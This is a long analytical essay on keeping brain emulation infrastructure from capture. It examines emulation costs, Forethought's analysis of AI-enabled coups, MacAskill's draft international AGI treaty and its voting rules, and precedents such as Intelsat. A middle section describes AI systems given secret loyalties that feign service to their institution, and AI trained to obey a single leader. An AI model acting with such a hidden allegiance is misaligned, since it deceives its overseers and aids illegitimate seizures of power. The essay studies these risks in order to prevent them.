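# Keeping brain emulation infrastructure from capture: ownership and governance designs

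## What emulation infrastructure is and what it means to capture it

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular brain as software. Technicians would preserve the brain, image it finely enough to see the connections between its cells, and use the images to build a program, called an emulation, that works enough like the brain to behave as the person would. Nobody has made an emulation of a human being. *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, which presents the views of six researchers at MIT's McGovern Institute for brain science, still calls the technology a "hypothetical process".

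Brain emulation infrastructure would include the plants that scan brains, the files they produce and the computers that run those files. Because an emulation could be copied like any software, whoever controls this infrastructure would decide whose minds run, how many copies of each there are and for whom they work. Lawyers, economists and AI researchers have proposed many ways to own and govern such infrastructure so that no company, small group or government can capture it. No country has enacted any of these proposals for emulation. Most come from debates about artificial intelligence or from older industries, and we can only infer how well they would apply to brain emulation.

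### From one brain to many copies

Suppose Ruth, a retired engineer, wants to be emulated after her death. She must first deal with whoever will keep her brain. Sparks Brain Preservation, an American non-profit, already offers preservation. According to its *Services* page, it charges $45,000 to send technicians to the place of death and fix the brain chemically, which holds its structure in place. It also has a form that lets next of kin arrange a relative's preservation, so even at this stage, the person who agrees may not be the person whose brain is preserved. But the keeper holds only a single physical object.

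Scanning destroys the brain. In one promising method, expansion microscopy, workers would cut Ruth's brain into about 1.2 million blocks of a cubic millimetre each, swell every block with a gel until the synapses (the junctions between nerve cells) are visible under an ordinary light microscope, then stain and photograph it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. A zettabyte is a billion terabytes. The recorded structure of her brain is her scan, and whoever runs the scanning plant, perhaps a technology company or a national laboratory, holds it first. If that holder loses the file, her brain can't be scanned again.

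Next, software traces each neuron through the images and lists its connections. Google Research and the non-profit E11 Bio are building tools for this. To run, the resulting wiring diagram also needs rules for how each type of neuron responds to its inputs and how its connections change with experience. Those rules probably differ much less between people than the wiring does, so they may have to be worked out only once. Whoever did so would then have power over every scan in the world, including scans kept by others, because no scan can be run without the rules. The wiring diagram and the rules together make a template, a stored emulation ready to start. Ruth's would take up a few petabytes, a tiny fraction of the raw images, and would fit in a single room.

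The last part of the infrastructure is hosting. A host supplies the computers on which a template runs, and each running instance is called a copy. The likely hosts are cloud companies, AI developers and governments, because they own the large data centres. A copy of Ruth cannot leave her host, which can pause her, start another copy beside her, or restart her from yesterday's state so that she forgets today.

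The technology does not require these roles to be separate. One company could own the microscopes, the tracing software, the templates and the data centre, and for a first attempt that might well be the cheapest arrangement. A recent fruit fly project shows on a small scale what can happen when a scan leaves its makers' control. TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system and developers are using it* (2026) reported in September that Google Research and the HHMI Janelia research campus had released a map of more than 166,000 neurons from an adult male fly, and that within days outside developers had it playing the video game *Doom*. The stakes are low with a fly, but if Ruth's scan were released, anyone with enough computers could run her. That is a problem for those who see openness as a safeguard.

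### How far the technology has got

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which gives the same outputs as the brain it imitates, from an emulation, which gives them for the same internal reasons. In their example, a language model trained on somebody's diary can write in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up. An emulation would either find the memory or report that there is none. To count as an emulation under their definition, a model needs at least a complete and verified wiring diagram, diverse cell types, connections that grow and disappear with use, and the interacting chemical systems that alter how whole regions behave. A model that meets this minimum could still be inaccurate.

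Schons acknowledges in *Building Brains on a Computer* that no existing model meets the standard for brain emulation. Researchers have finished wiring diagrams for roundworms and fruit flies. For the mouse, the largest densely mapped piece is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human piece is also about one cubic millimetre, a little under a millionth of the brain, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Recording living brains is harder still. Nobody has recorded the firing of more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in a worm with about 300 of them.

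In March 2026, Michael Andregg of Eon Systems, a company that works on emulation, made headlines with the claim that it had uploaded a fruit fly. His *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026) reported "91% behavior accuracy" from little more than the wiring diagram and a very simple model of a neuron. The technical account that the company published two days later, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest and does not repeat the 91% figure. The team had joined a published brain model, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, to a published virtual body with 87 joints. The two exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. Sugar or "virtual dust" on the body activates sensory neurons in the brain model, and a handful of output neurons then steer controllers trained to imitate the movements of real flies.

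The team chose by hand how strongly each of those output neurons moves the body. A living fly has more than a thousand such neurons. The virtual fly's vision has almost no effect on its behaviour, and the model largely lacks learning, hormones and hunger. Eon Systems itself warns against treating the result as proof that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's behaviour. The model is not yet an emulation by the standard of Zanichelli and colleagues, because its neurons are too simple and its connections never change. It is still an advance, because a brain model built on an actual wiring diagram drove a body through walking, grooming and feeding.

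Even less exists at human scale. In 2024 a team at Fudan University ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics chips for about five minutes of brain time, at 1/120th of natural speed. Schons points out that the team guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one of its members, at a resolution about a million times too coarse to show a cell.

Several newer projects promise "digital twins", which are easy to mistake for emulations. IT之家's *Claude Opus 5接入活体小鼠脑电信号，三晚构建出数字孪生体* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, describes how the San Francisco start-up Exin connected an AI model to a live mouse for three nights. The AI chose pictures and sounds, predicted the mouse's response, compared the prediction with the brain and muscle signals that followed, and corrected its model. It ran 2,185 of these trials on the third night alone. Stanford plans to build something similar for people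 by training a model on some 14,000 hours of brain imaging from about 100 volunteers, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Private donors are funding the project, and the university declined to disclose its budget. Both projects are simulations in the sense above, because they learn to predict a brain from the outside. No one has emulated a mouse, let alone a person. But a company could sell a convincing simulation of Ruth long before anyone can emulate her, and rules written only for emulations would not cover it.

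Schons guesses that the first human emulation will arrive in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, but allows that the date could be 20 to 50 years too early and the cost ten times too low. That emulation would also be generic, pieced together from many people's data, without any one person's memories. Ruth's template is further off. A generic emulation would raise its own problem, since none of the people whose data went into it could clearly claim it as theirs.

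### Who could afford it

Electron microscopes produced nearly all of today's brain wiring maps. Mapping one human brain with them would take about 190,000 microscope-years and something like $100 billion. Expansion microscopy, which swells tissue and images it with light microscopes, could be far cheaper. A rough 2026 estimate, based on the best published swelling method and the fastest light microscopes, puts a first human scan at about 16,000 microscope-years and roughly $4 billion. Finishing in a year would take 16,000 microscopes and one or two thousand laboratory workers to keep them supplied. Finishing in three months would take four times as many of both.

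Nobody has yet made those two techniques work together at the necessary resolution, so the $4 billion estimate is for equipment that does not exist. Schons extrapolates from the mouse at current equipment prices and estimates about $100 billion for the first human wiring map and tens of billions for each one after it. The two estimates differ by a factor of 25, so neither deserves much trust on its own, but even the lower one is more than a university department or a patients' association could afford.

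Running the result is expensive for a different reason, which is memory. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, and an emulation that can learn must keep the current state of every one of them at hand. At 32 bytes each:

170 × 10¹² synapses × 32 bytes ≈ 5.4 × 10¹⁵ bytes, or 5.4 petabytes

Storing some of the numbers less precisely might bring this down to 3.5 petabytes, and dropping the weakest synapses might reduce it to 2 petabytes or even 1. An H100, the Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit of AI computing capacity, has 80 gigabytes of memory. One copy running at the speed of a living brain would therefore need 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents. At 20,000 chips and a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, running Ruth costs $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year.

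Copying Ruth's template costs almost nothing, but running a second Ruth takes another 20,000 chips. One forecast puts the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2026 at about 40 million H100-equivalents. If all of them ran only emulations, they could host around 2,000 copies. Only a handful of companies and governments have data centres large enough to run even a few copies. Expertise is scarce too. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation. One of them, Philip Shiu, is first author of the fly brain model, worked on Eon's virtual fly and co-wrote the 2025 survey.

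High costs would therefore keep the number of first owners small, but it is much less clear how long this would last. Some estimates of the computing needed to do a brain's useful work are hundreds of times lower than estimates for simulating its biology, and engineers might find a way to compress an emulation towards the lower figure. If they did, many more people could afford to host one. The template would then become the thing worth stealing, and safeguards that depend on chips being scarce might eventually stop working.

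Emulation will probably arrive after AI that matches human experts, and that AI will probably outcompete it. AI progress is fast and heavily funded, while emulation requires years of slow laboratory work on tissue. Even with superhuman AI running the project, the physical steps would take six months on very optimistic assumptions, and more likely over a year. Emulations would also be expensive. At one to five times human speed, an hour of Ruth's work would cost 40 to 200 times what a senior professional charges, and her 20,000 chips could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 instances of a leading AI model. The argument is weakest if the world agrees to halt AI development, which might give emulations time to matter, but few people expect such a halt to happen and last.

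If this is right, the first organisation able to emulate people would very likely already control advanced AI and the data centres to run it, so emulation would begin with whatever concentration of power AI had produced. Anyone who seized a template would also usually want a particular person's knowledge, authority over others, or secrets, rather than cheap labour.

### What counts as capture

Capture means gaining control over who is scanned, which templates run, or how many copies run, without answering to the people the arrangement was meant to serve.

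A firm might capture emulation infrastructure through an ordinary purchase. If the trust that keeps Ruth's template goes bankrupt, a hosting company could buy its assets and start copies of her to finish designs that only she understood. A faction is a group that takes control from the body it belongs to. For example, the director of a public emulation programme could start unrecorded copies of one devoted deputy and give them posts that more sceptical colleagues used to fill. A state can use force. It could declare an emergency, send police to the data centre and start a copy of a dissident for questioning, then restart from the template every time the copy refuses to talk.

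An institution can take control of emulation infrastructure without capturing it. For example, a court that shuts down an abusive host takes control of templates, but this is not capture if the court answers to the public and to the people inside those templates. A weakness of the definition is that it measures an arrangement against its own purpose, so a founder could avoid the label of capture by writing a charter that serves only the founder. Asking whether a design resists capture is therefore useful only after asking whom the design should serve, and for emulations the answer has to include the people who were scanned.

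### Loyalty and access when the workers are copies

The closest existing analysis of such a takeover is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, which examines how a very small group could use advanced AI to seize a state. They note that even dictators need other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire and officials can refuse to sign, and this has limited leaders throughout history. They identify three ways AI could remove that limit. They did not write these with emulations in mind, so what follows about copies of people is extrapolation.

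With singular loyalty, a leader openly replaces staff with AI systems that obey only that leader. Developers could train an AI to do this, whereas an emulated person already has a conscience. But a leader with a scanner could get around that by finding one willing person and copying them a thousand times. Without copying, the leader must normally persuade a thousand people, some of whom will refuse or reveal the plan. The leader could even rehearse by starting a copy, giving it the order, seeing how it responds, then deleting it and trying different wording on another. But the copies would also share the original person's limits, so an order that the original would refuse might lose the leader all thousand officers at once, a risk that an army of varied individuals doesn't carry.

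A system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its institution while working for somebody else. Forethought worries mainly about the head of an AI company who has one generation of AI build a hidden allegiance into the next, until the compromised systems reach the military. An emulation could have a hidden allegiance because the scanned person had it in life, in which case every copy would have it too. Or somebody could alter the template after the scan, and the copies might sincerely deny any disloyalty because they would not know about it. Such a change could be harder to find than one in an AI system, since researchers understand so little about how the brain encodes a person's convictions.

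Exclusive access means a few people can use capabilities that everyone else lacks. For AI, Forethought expects this to grow as costs rise and as automation replaces the human researchers who now need to use the best models. For emulation, access would be exclusive from the start because of the cost of a scan and 20,000 chips. Exclusive access also makes the other two worse, because whoever has sole use of a host can test templates for obedience, or tamper with them, unobserved.

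Less of the coup scenario applies to early emulations than it might seem. Forethought imagines millions or billions of AI workers, assuming that each needs about as much computation as an efficient estimate of the brain. Early emulations would need far more and would number in the dozens. Nobody would rely on thirty copies of a loyal deputy to overthrow a government when AI could supply the labour. But those copies could be useful in the right thirty offices, particularly if the law reserved those offices for human beings and counted an emulation as one. A single copy would also be enough to put the dissident under questioning in danger.

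### Four questions for any design

How hard emulation infrastructure is to capture depends partly on whose agreement a captor would need. People's reluctance to cooperate has long been a check on those seeking control, and it can also limit control of machinery. If one administrator can start a template alone, a captor needs only that person, but if starting it takes a hospital, a court and a hosting company in another country, the captor must win over or coerce all three. This protection is much weaker if all three depend on the same ministry for their funding.

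Some kinds of capture are also harder to detect than others. A tank in front of a data centre is easy to see, but a changed line in a contract or a few extra copies on a private cluster may go unnoticed, although a copy that fills 20,000 chips is harder to hide than a file. It also matters who detects the capture, because an inspector who reports only to the captor gives no one else any warning.

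The capture of emulation infrastructure can be only partly undone. Courts can return shares and governments can dismiss directors, but nobody can recall a template once others have duplicated it, or undo what a copy has lived through. A design that prevents a seizure is therefore worth much more here than one that punishes it afterwards. Most company law has the opposite priority.

Every safeguard also creates a new power worth capturing, because it lets somebody refuse permission, inspect something or switch it off. An authority that can stop any unlawful copy can also stop lawful ones. A register of everyone who has been scanned would help an inspector find abuse, but it would also give a hostile government a list of names.

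## The case for one international authority

The most direct way to keep a company or a government from capturing human emulation is to forbid either from emulating humans alone. A group of countries would sign a treaty, set up a joint authority to scan brains and run templates, and ban human emulation everywhere else. Nobody has drafted such a treaty for emulation, but a fairly complete draft exists for AI, and several older organisations show how such an arrangement can turn out.

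A monopoly would remove the pressure to hurry. A laboratory with a rival close behind may skip the tests that distinguish a faithful emulation of a person from a damaged one, which might suffer. A laboratory without rivals can pause for six months to run them. Joint control deals with a different danger. If a single government owned the only emulation programme, one bad election could change who controls every template in the world. On a joint board, other governments would have a reason to object to misuse and some votes to oppose it.

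Speed matters less for emulation than for AI. If AI outcompetes emulated workers, as it probably will, a country gains little by emulating people first. That weakens the case for a monopoly, but it also makes a monopoly's delays less harmful, because preserved brains can wait. A ban on emulation outside the authority would be easiest to enforce at the scanning stage, because a plant with thousands of microscopes would be hard to hide.

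### MacAskill's proposal

The most detailed model is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), in which the philosopher Will MacAskill describes an organisation that would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The paper includes a draft treaty in plain English. MacAskill expects many of the details to be wrong, and *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) presents most of this work as unfinished research that Forethought doesn't plan to continue. But the proposal gives specific numbers, which few proposals on this scale do, so we can check whether they work.

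The founders would be the Five Eyes (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence) and four countries that the chip industry depends on: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its chip factories, to make China more likely to join later. Companies, individuals and other governments could buy shares.

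Members would agree not to train AI models above a certain size without permission. Countries that stayed outside but kept to the same limit would be "in good standing" and would get access to the models, a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. All other countries would be cut off from trade in AI.

The organisation would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do most of the building. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt, and it would own the results. Half of the computing power would be in the US and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches, and each country would hold part of the encrypted model.

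An emulation authority could work in much the same way, hiring a company to run the microscopes while keeping ownership of the scans. The founders would fit reasonably well too, because Germany and Japan are home to most of the leading makers of light microscopes. The bargaining would be harder to copy. MacAskill thinks allies could bring the US in by offering money, researchers and secure chip supplies, and by threatening to withhold chipmaking machines or sell them to China. The Dutch government seems unlikely to make that threat over brain scans. An emulation authority would more likely begin as a department of an AI authority that already had the data centres, under terms written for AI.

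Those terms might have expired by then. Members must replace MacAskill's interim treaty within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) defends this by arguing that people will design better permanent institutions after more thought and with help from AI. But if Schons is right to expect the first human emulation in the late 2040s, it would arrive under the replacement treaty, which nobody has outlined.

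Forethought also argues for fixing each country's votes in advance. If every person had a vote, a country could gain power by creating more digital citizens, which could include brain emulations. The cost of running copies would prevent this at first, but perhaps not for long. Forethought concedes that as populations change, fixed votes may become far out of proportion to the number of people each country represents.

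### Counting the votes

The US would hold 52% of the equity, and the eight other founders would share 15%. Countries in good standing would share another 10%, half split equally and half by population. The remaining 23% would go on sale in stages. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority of votes, so the US could make them alone. In MacAskill's summary, major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The US would therefore have to persuade five others, and any four founders could block a major decision.

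Needing two-thirds of the votes sounds like a serious constraint on a country with 52% of the equity, but it depends on whose equity votes. Companies and individuals would receive profits and no votes. Since the draft treaty sets its thresholds as fractions of "vote share", equity that they hold most likely drops out of the count. MacAskill does not settle whether countries in good standing could vote their 10%. They probably couldn't, because seats on the board go to countries with more than 1% of the investment, and these countries would have been given their shares. The possibilities look like this:

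| Equity that carries votes | Total votes | US share | Extra votes the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% | None |
| Founders and countries in good standing | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Founders and other countries that buy all 23% | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| All of these countries | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |

Until other countries buy shares, the US alone has two-thirds of the votes, with or without the reserved 10%. To bring it below two-thirds, other countries must buy more than 1 of the 23 percentage points if the reserved shares carry votes, or more than 11 if they don't. Every point that a company buys instead leaves the US stronger. The draft doesn't list the timing of sales among the major decisions, so the US could probably control that too.

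This leaves the requirement that enough founders agree as the only check on the US, and the draft treaty omits it. MacAskill includes it in the summary and in the table explaining the design, but the treaty requires only two-thirds of vote share. The omission is presumably an oversight in an unfinished document, but it would be a serious one. Major decisions include amending the treaty, excluding a country that wants to join and ruling on who is in good standing, so a country that could make them alone could take over without breaking the rules.

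Even with the founder count restored, the list of major decisions would need revising before anyone used it for emulation. It covers deploying and releasing a model, which we can read as starting Ruth's template for the first time and letting the file leave the building. It doesn't cover running more copies of her, so the US could order those by simple majority. An emulation treaty would have to list scanning and copying as separate major decisions.

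### How long Intelsat's founding terms lasted

MacAskill based the design on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first worldwide communications satellite network. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), he and Rose Hadshar point out that the US had the money and technology to build the network alone. It chose a joint project because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and because the likely alternative was a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T that would mostly ignore poor countries. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to work with other countries on a global system. Two years later the US, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries reached an agreement, and by 1969 the satellites covered the whole world.

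The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) gave the US 61.0 of 100 votes. Existing members' shares would shrink as new members joined, but newcomers could hold at most 17 votes in total, so the US would keep at least 83% of its 61 votes, or about 50.6. Forethought gives the starting share as 60.1% and the minimum as 50.5%. The 60.1% figure looks like an error, because 83% of it is just under half.

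Intelsat's rule for important decisions was more robust than MacAskill's. On fourteen kinds of decision, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's own votes by at least 12.5. The US could not supply those extra votes itself, however the shares changed. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 in total, so at least one European member also had to agree. If certain matters, including budgets, contracts and launches, stalled for 60 days, the requirement fell to exactly 8.5. The three non-European allies could then supply the extra votes, so Europe could delay the network but not block it. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

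MacAskill could adapt this rule by requiring the US to win a third of the votes it doesn't hold. The extra 12.5 votes required in 1964 were about a third of the other members' votes, so this would restrain the US in the same way, however many shares companies bought.

The US got these favourable terms in return for a promise to renegotiate them, and it kept the promise. Under the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, no member of the board could cast more than 40% of the votes. Under the voting article, which Japan's space agency JAXA reproduces, a substantive decision needed either four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, regardless of their share of the votes. The US now needed at least three other governors to join it in blocking such a decision. COMSAT also gave up management of the system, in a transition that lasted until 1979.

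A dominant country therefore handed over control on schedule. This is the best evidence for MacAskill's plan, but it is not very strong evidence about emulation. American negotiators in 1964 already expected their technical lead to shrink, and they cared most about a few early choices, such as what kind of satellite to build. Forethought accepts that the US might refuse such a bargain if it expected its lead in AI to grow. An authority with advanced AI and a stock of loyal copies might also be able to ignore a treaty, which owning satellites did not make possible.

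The permanent terms ended too. Regional satellites and then fibre-optic cables took business from Intelsat, and after the Cold War the US had less reason to court poor countries with satellite links. In July 2001 Intelsat transferred its satellites and contracts to a private company. A small treaty body, ITSO, remained to make sure the company kept serving the whole world without discrimination, including the "lifeline" customers who depended on it most.

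Unfortunately, Intelsat also funded its own supervisor, ITSO. According to ITSO's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), Intelsat refused to pay from 2019, and its bankruptcy then suspended the arbitration that ITSO had begun. By 2025 Intelsat was supplying so little information that ITSO could not assess whether it was meeting its public duties. The FCC (2025), the American communications regulator, approved Intelsat's sale to the satellite operator SES that year and found that those duties would continue unchanged. It noted in a footnote that the last lifeline contracts had expired in 2019. SES has agreed to fund ITSO until the end of fiscal 2028, so supervision may recover for a while.

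American majority control of Intelsat lasted less than nine years, and ownership by the treaty members lasted less than thirty-seven. Nobody captured Intelsat, and the changes went through agreed procedures. But a template may need protection for much longer. The major decisions in MacAskill's design include passing the project's intellectual property to a private company, so a future board could lawfully sell Ruth's template to a hosting firm and leave a supervisor funded by that firm. The competition that ended Intelsat had also kept it accountable to its members, who could use other networks if they were unhappy. An emulation monopoly would remove that check by forbidding alternatives.

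### The Human Brain Project, CERN and the Baruch Plan

The Human Brain Project is the closest anyone has come to a multinational emulation programme. The European Commission selected it in 2013 as a ten-year effort with a planned budget of about €1 billion, and its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, had spoken of simulating an entire human brain. In July 2014 more than 150 neuroscientists sent the Commission an open letter, and hundreds more signed later. They thought the project's science was too narrow and its management opaque. The project's leaders had just dropped a large part of cognitive neuroscience from the core programme. The signatories wanted an independent review and threatened to boycott the project's partner funding if the Commission didn't act.

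A mediation committee under Wolfgang Marquardt, the head of the Jülich research centre in Germany, reported in March 2015 and agreed with much of the criticism. It found that Markram chaired the project's decision-making bodies and also belonged to the advisory boards he reported to. Around the same time, the project's board of directors dissolved the three-member executive committee that Markram led and took over its work. The mediators also recommended that a new organisation backed by several institutions take over coordination of the project from a single Swiss university. The project ended in 2023 without simulating a human brain.

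This didn't require anyone to act in bad faith. A few people accumulated positions in a public project until they were partly overseeing themselves, and a faction could plausibly form inside an emulation authority the same way. The remedy took about eight months and depended on a large number of scientists who worked elsewhere and could criticize the project freely. Emulation is such a small field that an authority with a monopoly would employ or license practically everyone in it, so it's not clear who would be left to write the letter.

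CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is a more encouraging example. Its member states have shared expensive machines since 1954 with one vote each, and Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) lists it among the bodies that normally decide by majority. But CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results and keep out of military work, and an emulation authority could hardly publish people's brain scans. Seizing a particle collider also wouldn't give anyone power over other people, and CERN has never had the right to shut down other countries' laboratories.

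The precedent for that kind of monopoly is the Baruch Plan. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous atomic activity, starting with the uranium mines. Under the plan, the US would give up its bombs once inspection and penalties were working, and no country could veto the penalties. The Soviet Union wanted the US to destroy its bombs first and refused to surrender its veto. The plan had effectively failed by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

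One argument for an early treaty is that nobody has emulation yet, so nobody would have to give it up, unlike the atomic bomb. Governments created the International Seabed Authority before deep-sea mining was possible, but Forethought notes that without weighted voting they failed to get the US to join. ITER, the international fusion project, did attract the US, China, Russia and India, with 45% of the votes for the European Union and about 10% for each other member. Powerful countries will apparently join bodies with unequal votes, and an emulation authority couldn't enforce a monopoly without those countries.

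### Objections and MacAskill's replies

A committee of governments would be slow. MacAskill lists bureaucracy and poor decisions among the main worries about his AI plan, and responds by letting the US settle day-to-day matters while its allies vote on a short list of major ones. In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, Posner and Sykes (2014) find every major voting system controversial and unsatisfactory because it is so hard to make decisions quickly while protecting members who might lose from them. Slowness could let a competitor overtake an AI project, but for emulation it mostly means that preserved brains wait longer, so an emulation treaty could require more agreement than MacAskill's plan does.

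The nine founding countries have about 760 million people, less than a tenth of humanity, so most of the world would have no say. MacAskill calls the arrangement "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". One defence is that the US would accept nothing broader. Forethought also argues that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people increases representation a hundred-million-fold, while then including everyone increases it only about another tenfold. It adds that in a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join.

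The multiplication is a reasonable way to think about avoiding a dictator. It is much less persuasive to somebody in Lagos whose scan the authority holds and whose government has no seat. Emulated people would be even worse off, because, as Forethought acknowledges, neither a coalition of democracies nor a worldwide democracy would represent digital minds. Forethought treats this as a reason not to expect much from wider membership. It is also a reason for an emulation authority to give the people inside the templates some representation of their own, which MacAskill's treaty, written for AI, does not provide.

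More members would also mean more places to steal a template from. A reply in the online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suggests keeping membership small, requiring strict security from contractors and sharing only some of the technical information, whereas Intelsat shared all of it. The reply also makes the fair point that countries inside a joint project have less reason to build their own. With brain scans, the authority could go further and share no personal data with members, since a government can vote on how many copies should run without having anyone's scan.

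The hardest objection to answer is that the authority itself would be worth capturing. Forethought thinks the first organisation to build AGI could become a world government in practice if AI then improves fast enough. It prefers to have several governments in charge because the others can resist if one turns authoritarian, and MacAskill adds that most leaders of democracies don't want to be dictators. Sharing control this way protects the authority against one bad member. But Forethought also observes that a government can take over a dangerous private company, while outsiders would find it harder to restrain a coalition that controlled the whole chip supply chain. If the coalition went wrong, or a faction inside it took charge, nobody would be strong enough to intervene.

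MacAskill is unsure about the proposal. A summary of a February 2026 interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, presents the joint project mainly as safer than an American one, not necessarily as the ideal. In a footnote to the proposal, he says he has become more hesitant since first writing it, partly because AI progress may accelerate less dramatically and partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI systems behave well. The commercial argument doesn't apply to emulation. Customers want AI that does what they ask, so companies have a reason to provide it, but a company that sells Ruth's labour has no similar reason to care what she wants.

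### What capturing it would take

Under the draft treaty, one founding government could misuse the authority until other countries bought shares, although doing so would nominally take six, including the US. The American representative could always make ordinary decisions alone, and whoever controlled the White House would control that representative. The other founders might also have limited independence from the US, since most of them rely on it for their defence. A contractor's employees could start an extra copy of an emulation at night without any votes, so the authority would depend on good internal controls as much as on its treaty.

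An open takeover would be hard to miss, because nine governments would have staff and money in the project. Quiet abuse would be harder to detect, because the organisation that ran the copies would also count them. Intelsat shows the risk of making a supervisor depend on the company it supervises for both money and information. Founders could reduce this risk by each paying for their own inspectors and letting them report home directly. Inspectors from four allied governments would be harder to silence than a single inspectorate, although they might agree to ignore a copy of someone all four governments considered a terrorist.

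If the authority were captured, having a single custodian would help at first. There would be fewer places to search for stolen templates, and the other founders could cut off its money and chips. But they could not move Ruth to a better host, because the treaty would have banned all the others. They would have to reform the authority from within, under voting rules that its captor might already have rewritten.

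The monopoly would also let its board decide who in the world may be emulated, a power nobody has now. The board could refuse a dissident who wanted to be scanned, or charge a price that only friendly governments could pay, and neither decision would look much like a seizure.

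## The case for many independent projects and open methods

The alternative to one authority is to let several organisations scan and run people independently. If Ruth's host mistreated her, her family could try to move her template to another host, which they couldn't do under MacAskill's treaty. Somebody who seized one of ten equal projects would control only a tenth of the templates. The other nine would still have experts who could work out what had happened, and a commercial reason to publicise it. The neuroscientists who forced changes at the Human Brain Project were able to largely because they worked elsewhere, and independent projects would keep people like them in jobs.

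Open methods would also let people outside the existing projects check the work and start projects of their own. But they would make a stolen template easier to run, because a thief needs both software and computers, and openness makes at least the software easier to get.

### Eckersley and Sandberg on the order of events

The computer scientist Peter Eckersley and the emulation researcher Anders Sandberg addressed this trade-off in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014). They asked whether emulation could be catastrophic and whether any policy would make it safer, and concluded that the risk probably depends on the order in which the research leading up to emulation happens.

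They think emulation is safer if it comes sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. While one copy needs 20,000 chips, nobody can flood an economy with emulated workers, and governments have time to learn from what goes wrong with the first dozen. If computers were a thousand times cheaper, a single successful scan could become thousands of workers within days. It may be too late to act on this advice. AI companies are building enormous data centres for their own purposes, so if emulation arrives in the late 2040s, as Schons guesses, plenty of computing power will probably be available to run it.

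With less confidence, they suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start, and presumably no single emulation or its owner would have much of a lead. One drawback is that people who don't understand how a brain encodes loyalty can't check whether somebody has altered it.

The rest of the argument depends on computer security. If owners can enforce their property rights in processor time, anyone who wants to run a copy of an emulation has to buy or rent the computers, and emulation is comparatively safe. If processor time is easy to steal, emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between countries. Open emulation technology is safer than secret technology if computers are secure, but it may be more dangerous if insecurity is "deep and unavoidable". Eckersley and Sandberg see some reasons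 to expect secure computers, so they tentatively recommend open scientific methods and free, open-source software.

Their recommendation depends on that expectation being correct, and Eckersley later described an obstacle to it. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley* (2015), he said that engineers could build computers that keep data encrypted at every stage, but that nobody does because such machines are less convenient to work with. Cloud servers decrypted data to process it, so an intruder on one could read a template while it ran.

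### Methods, software, templates and computers

Openness could apply to scanning methods, emulation software, templates or computers, but it is a much better idea for some than for others. Eckersley and Sandberg recommend it only for methods and software.

If the first laboratory to scan a brain published its methods, a second could repeat the work, and outsiders could judge whether a scan was good enough to run. The second laboratory would still need thousands of microscopes, so publication alone would create few new scanning plants. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* objects that researchers can't reach a whole emulation without making partial ones first, and that partial ones would give AI developers dangerous new capabilities. This objection is strongest if emulation research is ahead of AI. But AI will probably match human experts well before anyone emulates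 a human brain, and AI developers would then gain less from partial emulations.

Open emulation software matters more for preventing capture. Publishing the rules for how neurons respond would stop whoever worked them out from deciding which scans anyone else could run. Outside programmers could also search the code for hidden changes, such as a routine that makes copies more obedient, although they would need a way to confirm that a host was running the published version. But somebody who stole Ruth's template would then need only the computers to run it.

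Publishing Ruth's template would let anyone with a host question her about her life and the secrets her friends told her, put her to work, or hurt her. Neither she nor her family could ever take the file back. Laboratories share maps of fly brains freely, but people shouldn't do the same with human templates. If emulations can suffer, anyone who downloaded a generic emulation pieced together from many donors could make it suffer too, even though releasing one may seem safer.

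Cryptography may one day offer a way around this. The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2021) describes how programmers could modify a digital person's code so that the person keeps control of their surroundings and can't be copied or rewound without permission, even by an adversary who has the code. He says this would be very expensive with current cryptography, and thinks it will probably always be too expensive for most digital people.

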